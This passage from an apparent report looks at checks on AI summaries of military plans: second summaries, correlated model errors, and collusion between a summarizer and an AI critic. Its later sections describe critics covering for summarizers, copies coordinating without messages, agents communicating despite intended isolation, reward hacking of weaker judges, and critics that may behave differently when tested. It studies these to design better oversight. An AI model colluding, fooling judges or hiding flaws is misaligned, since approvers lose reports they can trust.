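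This method fails if the model is consistently wrong. If a summarizer and a second copy of the same model both mistake step 27 for a routine step, an approver could question them for an hour without finding a contradiction between their answers. Their answers contradict only the text of the step, so someone has to show the approver that text.

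## Second summaries from other developers and the problem of shared errors

Second summaries, written by models from different developers, give the approver more than one account of the plan. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software gives the complete plan, including its annexes, to two or more models, with the same instructions about length and purpose.
2. Each model writes its summary without seeing the others.
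3. A program or a further model lists the points on which the summaries differ, with the step or page that each point comes from.
4. The approver looks up those points in the plan.

When the summaries differ, the approver can check the plan to see which is right, and doesn't have to decide which model is more trustworthy. But this only tests whether the summaries are accurate. If both report step 27 accurately, comparing them will show no difference, even if the step is unlawful.

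Two one-page summaries of a long plan will differ in many places because each leaves out most of the plan. Suppose each mentions 15 of the 40 steps in the port plan, and 10 of those are the same. Ten steps then appear in only one summary, so the approver has to read a quarter of the plan. With hundreds of pages of annexes, the list of differences would be too long to check. Narrower instructions, such as telling every model to state the conditions under which anyone may open fire, would shorten it.

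### Step 27 in one summary and in none

Suppose the first summary states that escorts "respond to threats under standing rules", and the second states that escort drones may fire on a vessel that does not answer a hail within 60 seconds. The comparison puts the two sentences side by side, and the approver reads step 27. The second model only had to include the rule, whereas a critic would have had to recognize it as dangerous or as missing from the first summary.

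Suppose instead that the second summary states that escorts "protect the ships in line with existing rules of engagement". This means the same as the first summary in different words, so the comparison shows agreement. The approver signs with more confidence than a single summary would have given, but the drones still follow step 27.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omission leaves no passage to inspect. A second summary can reveal the omission only if it includes what the first left out, so the method is less useful the more often models leave out the same things.

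### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and deciding each result by a vote among the versions' outputs. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

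The program versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, based on the test statistic in the paper. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent this, since all the common faults the researchers analyzed involved programs from both. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers forgot one of the ways they can. Knight and Leveson attributed that fault to a poor grasp of geometry. They also thought it likely that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

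Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objects that some critics described it inaccurately. The two researchers had concluded from one small program that the method may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independent errors would predict, not that it never works.

### The chance that both models miss a fault

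Let each of two models miss a given kind of fault with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses. A value of 0 means that one model's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the result for independent models. The second is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from the models missing the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this relation to measure how much an AI auditor adds when it resembles the system it audits.

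The table applies the formula to 100 plans, each with one serious fault that a summary should report. Each model misses 20 of the faults, so $p = 0.2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Faults both models miss | Faults only the second model reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.77 | about 16 | about 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Correlation also changes what an approver should conclude from agreement. Suppose one plan in ten contains a provision the approver would want to know about, each summary leaves it out 20 percent of the time, and no summary invents one. If one summary mentions no such provision, the chance that the plan contains one is 2.2 percent. If two independent summaries mention none, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. But if $r$ is 0.77, the chance falls only to 1.8 percent, so an approver who assumes independence underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of four.

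### What two models can share

Two summarizers can differ in their context, weights, training data, developer and sources, and each difference removes a different cause of shared errors.

A second model has a fresh context when it starts without the conversation in which the first did its work. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it over many rounds. The critic usually remembers the earlier rounds. If it accepts the proof, a new copy without that history reviews it. On one problem in a mathematics challenge, the critic with the history accepted drafts in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected every one. The human referees also judged the final solution incomplete.

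Both critics had the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. The history therefore probably made the first critic too lenient, although a model's responses also vary by chance from run to run. This gives an approver a reason to start every summary in a new session, even when the same model writes them all.

A fresh context can't correct an error that comes from the model itself. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim that neither the proof nor its cited papers established, and the referees rejected the proof. When Schmitt and colleagues tried the system on problems from researchers, two of the 21 solutions that received feedback solved an easier problem than the researcher had posed. They note that the critic is unlikely to catch this kind of error because it interprets the question the same way as the solution's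 author.

Using a model with different weights helps with such errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, so much of the error was still shared.

One possible reason is that models with different weights were trained on much of the same public text, so they may have learned the same idea of what is routine in a military plan. An approver usually can't check whether this happened.

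The developer's name is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to how else two models differ. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that a different developer does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. But a different developer does make different choices in later training, and the second model is under a different company's control. That matters if the worry is that a model leaves things out on purpose.

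Finally, each model can have separate access to the sources. If software cuts the plan off before the annexes, every model will summarize the same incomplete file. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a similar example from a register of web addresses, where 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the records were genuine but covered only the beginning of each file. Each summarizer should therefore receive the original plan, not an extract that the first summarizer prepared, and software should confirm that each has reached the last page.

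Outside sources matter even more for soundness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. When Schmitt and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the proof that the critic had wrongly accepted, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After they showed it a correct human solution, it recommended major ones. A model that checks step 27 against the text of the standing rules has a similar advantage over one that relies on its general knowledge of such rules.

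### An experiment with 150 planted errors

Song tested several of these differences on 30 texts (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts. The same model and three models from other developers reviewed them.

Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review paired with one by an outside model found 56.7 percent, a statistically significant improvement. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. The improvement could therefore have come from GPT-5.4's skill at reviewing rather than from using two different models.

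The overlap between reviewers also suggests that a different model helps somewhat. Two reviews by the same model both found 52 percent of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37 to 46 percent for two reviews by different models. A fresh session alone made no significant difference here, unlike in ProofCouncil. The experiment has weaknesses. Software matched the reviews to the errors by location and keywords, and the records for the same-model reviews omit the raw output.

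Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors. The experiment measured reviews rather than summaries, so it does not show how often two summaries would leave out the same provision.

### Shared errors among language models

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

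Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company. An approver who chooses the two best models from two developers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

The 60 percent measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of $r$, which depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. For summaries, the difference matters most when both misstate a rule. The comparison still alerts the approver if they misstate it in different ways, but not if both make the same false statement.

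Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They compared 130 models using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Their study covered multiple-choice tasks too, so it doesn't show that the same is true of long summaries.

The researchers also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The model that compares the summaries should therefore only list differences and leave the approver to settle them from the plan. If it also decides which differences matter, it too may treat the 60-second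 rule as routine and discard the only mention of it.

The 0.77 in the table comes from a forecasting study. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro left out questions that the models had probably seen answered in their training data.

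The 0.77 is useful in the formula as an example of strong dependence, but the resulting 16 percent is not a measurement or prediction of how often flaws in plans would be missed. The models are now old, and they were predicting events instead of reporting the contents of a document. The way Spiro defined an error also raises the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the outcome is the same for both models, two cautious forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent would have highly correlated errors even if their reasoning had nothing in common.

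### Measurements on current models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges picking the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from one collection, the models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs about safety, they were right 71 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60.

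Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this gives about 1.4. The figure measures how much statistical information the votes contain but does not by itself predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The task was also short and partly a matter of taste, unlike finding a firing rule in an annex.

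*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, a 2026 benchmark of AI code reviewers, is closer to that task. It gave agents proposed code changes that contained real security flaws. All the agents missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one flaw, on average, would have been missed by all of them. The agents also did worse when the cause of a flaw was spread out, as it often is in a plan. They found about 70 percent of flaws with a cause in one file, but 39 percent of those that involved five or more.

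Some pairs of models seem to make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while the errors of several other leading models had an average correlation of 0.90. The exact values are uncertain with so few tasks, but the contrast shows that the average correlation across many models is a poor guide to the correlation for a particular pair. Anyone choosing two summarizers would need to test them together on plans with planted flaws.

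Studies disagree somewhat about whether better models share more errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of the others. This may not contradict the earlier results, because many of the others were weak, and strong models may resemble each other while differing from weak ones. Hossain and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

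In the same programming study, failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what a program must handle. If summaries behave similarly, models will make the same mistakes most often on unusual provisions, which an approver would particularly want to see. Changing the models' instructions made almost no difference to the overlap in the study.

### Whether a partly independent summary is worth having

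Models do not have to be fully independent to catch some of each other's errors. In the formula, the second model reports a fault that the first missed with probability

$$p(1-p)(1-r),$$

which is above zero unless the models always miss the same faults. Even with $r = 0.77$, the second summary in the table reveals about four of the 20 faults that the first missed. This may well justify the small cost of running another model, as long as the approver has time to check the differences and does not read the remaining sections of the plan less carefully because two summaries agree.

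*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides evidence for this by repeating the interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. But combining the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

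Voting helped unevenly, which the average doesn't show. It eliminated the failures of one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times alone. But nearly a third of the trios still failed, some of them on 419 tests, because at least two of their three programs had the same fault. For example, many programs drew a circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit. A vote among five programs brought only 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and 24 percent when one model had written all five.

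An approver can catch more errors by listing the differences between summaries than by taking a majority vote. If two of three summaries leave out step 27, a vote discards the one that mentions it. With a list of differences, the approver would see the disagreement and check the plan, so the omission would go unnoticed only if all three models left out the step.

However, adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which some misses have a common cause that affects every reviewer, and the rest are independent. With $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, two models together miss 12.0 percent of all faults and three miss 11.2 percent. Adding more models cannot bring the figure below 11.1 percent, because common causes hide that share of faults from every model.

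A weaker model with different blind spots could be more useful than another strong one. When two models miss faults at different rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$, the probability that both miss one is

$$p_A p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Suppose the first model misses 20 percent of faults. If a second strong model also misses 20 percent, and the correlation between them is the 0.56 found between leading judges, 13 percent of faults will be missed by both. If the second model is a weak one that misses 40 percent, and the correlation is the 0.07 found between leading and small judges, about 9 percent will be missed by both. These correlations come from judges choosing between responses, so they may not hold for summaries. The weak model would also make more mistakes of its own, and the approver would have to look up each resulting difference. In Song's experiment, a lightweight outside reviewer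 working alone did no better than the original model.

A checker has to start from the plan to find a rule that every summary leaves out. COVERAGE-TRACE changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how this affects the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If changing a time limit from 60 seconds to ten minutes makes almost no difference, the summary probably does not report the limit. But someone first has to choose that fact to test.

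*OmitEHR* (2026) makes this choice for hospital records by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote. For each sentence in a record, it estimates the probability that a clinician would have included the information and checks whether the AI summary contains it. A military version could learn from summaries that staff officers wrote for earlier plans, so its standard of importance would come from people rather than another language model. It might still give step 27 a low score if no earlier plan had contained such a rule.

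## Collusion between summarizer and critic

A critic colludes with the summarizer if it notices a flaw and lets it pass, to the summarizer's benefit. Suppose the port summary leaves out step 27 and the critic reports no serious objection. The approver can't tell from this whether the critic colluded or missed the rule, and the two problems call for different remedies.

| Why the critic did not report step 27 | Did it recognize the flaw? | What would help |
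|---|---|---|
| Incompetence: it lost track of the step in a long plan | No | A better critic or a narrower task |
| Correlated error: like the summarizer, it took the step for routine | No | A critic with different training |
| Flattery: it tends to approve of whatever it reads | Usually not | Training that does not reward agreement |
| Collusion: it let the omission pass for the summarizer's benefit | Yes | Less to gain from silence, more from objecting |

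Flattery is the least clear case of collusion. A critic that approves of nearly everything has usually not looked for flaws, but it could also notice the firing rule and leave it out of its critique because approvers have tended to prefer good news. It would then be helping the summarizer only by accident. Evidence that the critic recognized a flaw doesn't prove collusion either, because Saunders and colleagues found that models sometimes rate a text as flawed but can't explain what is wrong with it.

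A critic can also collude without recognizing a flaw. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes supervisors who misreport what they found from supervisors who agree beforehand not to look. A critic that skips every passage on the use of force would seem merely incompetent. A tester could show it step 27 and ask whether the summary reports the rule. A correct answer would suggest that the critic had the ability but did not use it, although a pointed question is also easier to answer than an open one.

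A critic may be able to recognize a false claim but unwilling to report it. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues deliberately made a critic uncritical on one subject and found that it let false claims on that subject pass even though it knew the right answers. They also found that training corrected this less when the judges were weaker.

### Three conditions for collusion

A summarizer and critic can collude only if they have a common interest, each can predict the other or signal to it, and the critic is rewarded too little for exposing flaws in the summary.

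The summarizer and critic can develop a common interest without anyone intending it. If a company trains both models and counts an official's signature as a success for each, both score higher when the official signs the port plan.

Rewards affect a model mainly during training, when the developer scores its outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The critic that an approver later uses has the habits it learned in training.

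A simple calculation shows when objecting pays. Let $R$ be the critic's reward if the approver upholds an objection, $P$ the penalty if the approver rejects it, and $B$ the benefit of staying silent. If the approver will uphold the objection with probability $p$, objecting pays when $pR - (1-p)P > B$, or

$$p > \frac{B+P}{R+P}.$$

With $R = 10$, $P = 5$ and nothing to gain from silence, the critic should object whenever $p$ is above one third. If silence is worth 4, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If silence is worth 10 or more, objecting is never better than silence, even when the approver is certain to agree. An approver who tends to side with a fluent summary lowers $p$ and so weakens the critic's reason to object.

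### Why copies may need no message

Copies of a model can coordinate without communicating, because each can guess what the other will do. Two friends who lose each other at a railway station may both go to the main clock for the same reason, but copies can guess even better, since a summarizer can estimate what the critic will object to from what it would object to itself. If one copy tends to leave out rules like step 27 and the other tends to let such omissions pass, the omissions can go unreported, and a monitor that reads all their messages will find no sign of coordination.

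Even programs that are not copies of each other can learn to coordinate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs competed repeatedly and learned from the results. A summarizer and a critic could have a similar opportunity to learn to coordinate if developers trained them together on thousands of plans.

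But being able to predict each other does not give two copies a reason to cooperate. Two copies of a chess program can predict each other well and still play to win.

### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Organizations have a similar problem with people. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, article 1986) analyzed a hierarchy with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor sees more of the work than the principal does and reports on it. Tirole's examples include a government, its defense department and a contractor, as well as military leaders, a colonel and a regiment. In the port example, the approver is the principal, the critic is the supervisor and the summarizer is the agent.

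If all payments are in the open, the principal can get an honest report by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. This stops working when the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. Tirole describes a worker who makes parts and a supervisor who checks a sample for faults. To add numbers, suppose the worker earns 100 minus 10 for every reported fault, and the sample contains three faults. An honest report leaves the worker with 70. If the supervisor reports no faults, the worker gets 100, and the two have an extra 30 to share. In the extreme case where the principal observes only that the parts arrived, Tirole shows that the supervisor is useless.

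The principal could offer the supervisor more than 10 for each fault, so that the worker can't afford to bribe the supervisor to stay quiet. But the supervisor might then invent faults. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) found in a similar model that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the report is "hard" information, meaning roughly that the supervisor can withhold evidence but not forge it. A quotation from step 27 is hard information, unlike a claim that frightened families will board slowly, because software can look up the quotation in the plan.

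Tirole points out that hidden rewards are usually not money. Among models, they might be mutual leniency. If two models take turns as summarizer and critic, and each earns rewards when its own summaries pass, each benefits if both are lenient. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to maintain, and sees this as one reason organizations use outside consultants and some civil servants move between posts.

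The comparison is limited because a new session of the same critic has the same weights, and therefore the same habits, whereas a colonel who moves to another regiment leaves old friendships behind.

### Whether capable models would collude anyway

Eric Drexler, an engineer who also writes on AI safety, thinks that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for AI systems far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument from his earlier work. Collusion is easier when:

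- only a few systems have to take part;
- it can succeed even if some of them refuse;
- the systems are similar;
- they can communicate freely;
- they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do;
- they all know that these conditions hold.

Reversing these conditions makes collusion fragile, and Drexler argues that good design often reverses them anyway. For example, a designer who wants better answers would already use several different systems and have some of them criticize the others.

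A summarizer and a single critic built on the same model meet several of the conditions for collusion. Three critics from different developers would meet fewer of them if each read the port plan separately. Any one of the three could expose the omission by quoting step 27. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of staying silent, all three would stay silent only one time in eight. But similar training could make them all stay silent more often than that, just as it could make them share errors.

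Others expect sufficiently capable systems to coordinate anyway. Models that would all do better by covering for each other have a reason to look for a way to do it, and people may not foresee what they find. Giving the models opposed tasks may not be enough, because a model's task can differ from its goal. A critic might earn a point for every flaw it reports and still care more about an outcome that the summarizer also wants. The two could gain by cooperating unless every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, and developers probably cannot give models such precisely opposed goals.

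Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. But the person approving a plan has to rely on a particular arrangement, and a single critic is a weak check by Drexler's criteria. He proposes that people choose between plans with advice from several AI systems that compete to identify problems.

Several of the conditions depend on keeping models apart, which can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined an incident during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to isolate them. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. An approver should therefore not assume that models are isolated because the design calls for it, or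 that each model will pursue only its own score. But many of these agents had the same goal from the start, and METR was not studying critics whose task was to expose the others, so the incident doesn't show how often a critic would cover for a summarizer.

### Training two copies with opposed rewards

The best evidence on how opposed rewards affect copies of a model comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026. The team trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family both as a generator, which solved competition mathematics problems, and as a critic, which responded to the solutions. Both roles used the same weights, but neither had access to the other's reasoning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the team did not train, and it had no access to either role's reasoning.

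The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favored the generator, the generator's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$, apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules. With six votes out of eight, for example, the generator got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The two rewards always summed to 1, so the copies could not both gain by cooperating, at least within the game.

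For comparison, the team trained the generator against the same judge without a critic. They also trained it with the correct answers as the reward, to estimate how well it could do. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

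The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small and is based on only three runs without a critic and four with one. The team calculated a probability of over 99 percent that training with a critic was better, but notes that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

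The larger benefit was that the judge stayed reliable for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, because it was learning to convince the judge rather than to solve the problems. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

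This stability matters for tasks such as summarizing plans, where developers have no answer key. They can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

### Evidence that bears on collusion

The DeepMind team did not measure collusion, such as how often the critic recognized an error and let it pass. But some of their results show how rewards can override other influences on a critic.

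Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. A version instructed to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward for winning had more effect than the instructions.

In another test, the team told the generator to give wrong answers. In some runs with a weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. At first, this critic often missed obvious errors or accepted faulty mathematics, as a colluding critic would. After training, the generator ignored its instructions and solved problems about as accurately as in the normal runs. But the critic continued to invent errors, and the judge kept accepting them.

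This is encouraging, but the models had only been told to misbehave. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* calls this a relatively mild test and leaves learned misbehavior for future work. In a blog post about the paper, the DeepMind team adds that AIs that are already somewhat misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". The team's approach is to start with models that do not yet collude and train them in a way that discourages collusion.

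The team keeps the trained generator and discards the critic, so they can accept a dishonest critic as long as the generator's answers improve. But an approver who wants to read the critic's objections to the port summary needs the critic to be honest.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Giving the summarizer and critic opposed rewards removes one reason for the critic to hide flaws, but it also gives the critic a reason to invent them. In the DeepMind team's early runs, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favored long texts. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The limit kept training stable, but the team concedes that it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

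Fifty words are plenty for the objection about step 27, but an objection to the evacuation's fuel estimate might need several pages.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge without a reply. A reply did not help when the judge was normal. An approver with little time resembles the weakened judge, so it may be worth letting the summarizer reply to the critic and using software to check every quotation.

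*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a less favorable result. They also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge, and the solutions became more accurate. But the critics learned to win with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The DeepMind team points out that Wells and colleagues used easier math problems, most of which the model could already solve, so they had to restrict its reasoning. The rules also differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

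A critic that denounces every summary in the same terms does the opposite of colluding, but it can still leave the approver with an unsafe plan. The approver will learn to ignore it, even when it is right about step 27.

How much judge hacking occurs also depends on the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports training small models on school mathematics against different judges, without critics. With a judge of three billion weights, the share of the smallest model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a judge of seven billion weights from the same family, the share accepted rose only from 47 to 58 percent, and the share that were correct stayed at 33 percent.

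The DeepMind team wrote that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. Wang found that the degree to which a model fooled the judge correlated with the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to show whether that ability or the judge's weakness relative to the model explained the result. Either explanation would be a reason to give the approver more time and more access to the plan.

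Results from mathematics may also overstate how well debate would work on military plans, because a judge can check a calculation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks without checkable answers. Models trained against judges with reasoning abilities learned to write outputs that also misled strong judges such as GPT-4.1. The study did not include a critic, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented this.

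### Separation and rotation

An approver's organization can act on all three conditions for collusion. To reduce common interests, it can buy the summarizer and the critic from different developers and have different operators run them. The critic's operator should not earn more when officials approve plans. If one contractor supplies both models and hires the critic's developer as a subcontractor, the government has the problem Tirole describes, in which the supervisor and the agent make their own arrangement after the main contract. The government would avoid this by contracting directly with the critic's operator.

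The organization could rotate critics by keeping several and choosing one at random for each plan. This makes it harder for the models to predict each other and prevents the summarizer's training from adapting to a single critic. Idowu and colleagues note that agencies rotate staff for a related reason, because regulators who deal with the same industry for years can adopt its way of thinking without noticing. But every additional critic needs testing, and a random choice will sometimes pick the weakest one.

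Names are a poor guide to whether a critic has changed. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy a model, alter it slightly and release it under a new name, which would separate the copy from the original's bad record. The organization should therefore keep records for each exact version and ask which other models share its origin.

### Rewards and penalties

The most direct remedy is to reward critics for confirmed flaws, which raises $R$ in the formula above. The person who confirms a flaw should have the plan and check the critic's evidence, because rewarding critics for merely convincing a busy approver would encourage judge hacking.

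Penalties for false objections discourage critics from inventing flaws, but they can also discourage valid objections. With $R = 10$ and nothing to gain from silence, a penalty of 1 makes objecting worthwhile when the chance of success is above 9 percent. A penalty of 40 raises that threshold to 80 percent, so a critic might withhold an objection to step 27 that is fairly likely to succeed. A low penalty makes sense for objections about the use of force, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to deal with, while a missed rule could get people killed. The penalty could be higher for objections about bus timetables.

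Another option comes from laws against cartels, which often spare the first member to confess. When the European Commission fined truck manufacturers for fixing prices, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI agents, with larger rewards for earlier reports. For the port plan, a developer could give the largest reward to the first critic that exposes a flaw the others have passed, so each critic would risk losing that reward by staying silent.

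Penalties for collusion itself are harder to apply because someone must first detect it. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large penalty on prices above the market average nearly eliminated collusion between pricing programs. A flaw that every model has concealed is harder to observe than a price. Even after a person finds the flaw, it may be impossible to show that the critic had recognized it.

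### What drills with planted flaws can test

A drill with planted flaws shows whether a critic can find a flaw and report it. Passing the drill is much weaker evidence that the critic will report a flaw when it would gain from staying silent. If a tester inserts step 27 into a plan and removes it from the summary, the summarizer had no part in the flaw. Hiding it may benefit neither model, so even a critic that would collude to hide a real flaw might still report this one. A critic might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

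Suppose an honest critic reports 80 percent of flaws, whether planted or real, while a colluding critic reports 80 percent of planted flaws but only 10 percent of real ones. Both would get the same score in every drill, because drills measure only how many planted flaws a critic reports. A poor score would still be useful, because it would show that the critic is unreliable, whatever the reason.

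Testing whether a critic is willing to report flaws requires real flaws, so people have to read some plans in full, choosing them at random after the critic has finished. If one plan in ten has a serious flaw, reading 50 plans would turn up about five. A critic that reports 80 percent of such flaws would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing four or more of the five, so missing that many would be a strong sign that something is wrong, even with so few cases.

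The critic could still be missing real flaws because they are harder to find than planted ones. To check, the tester could show each missed passage to a fresh copy of the critic and ask what the passage permits and whether the summary reports it. If the copy can't answer, the critic probably lacks the ability to recognize the flaw. If the copy answers correctly every time, the cause could be poor attention to long documents or unwillingness to report. The tester could then give the critic equally long plans whose summaries contain similar flaws, with some summaries written by its usual partner and others by an unrelated model. If the critic reports far fewer flaws in its partner's summaries, it is either sharing the partner's errors or protecting it, and in both cases the approver needs a different critic.

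## Whether these checks work on operational plans

Most of the evidence on critics, debate and second summaries comes from studies of short stories, mathematics, computer code, scientific papers and clinical notes. Operational plans differ from these texts in several ways, most of which make checking harder.

### How a plan differs from the test materials

The longest passages in the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues had about 2,900 words. The documents behind a real plan can total 40,000 words, which take nearly three hours to read.

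Most tests also use questions with known answers, such as who committed the crime in a detective story. An operational plan has no single right answer. Two competent staffs can write different plans for the same evacuation, both of which may be good, and they may disagree about what a one-page summary has to mention. A tester can still plant a flaw and see whether a critic reports it, but nobody can list every flaw in the plan to compare with the critic's report.

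Some problems in a plan can be seen only by reading two steps together. Suppose step 12 of the port plan moves civilian radio traffic to a new channel at noon, while the drones in step 27 hail vessels on the old one. No vessel would hear the hail, so the drones may fire on any of them after 60 seconds. A summary could report both steps accurately and the approver might still miss the problem. AI code reviewers had similar trouble with security flaws that involved five or more files.

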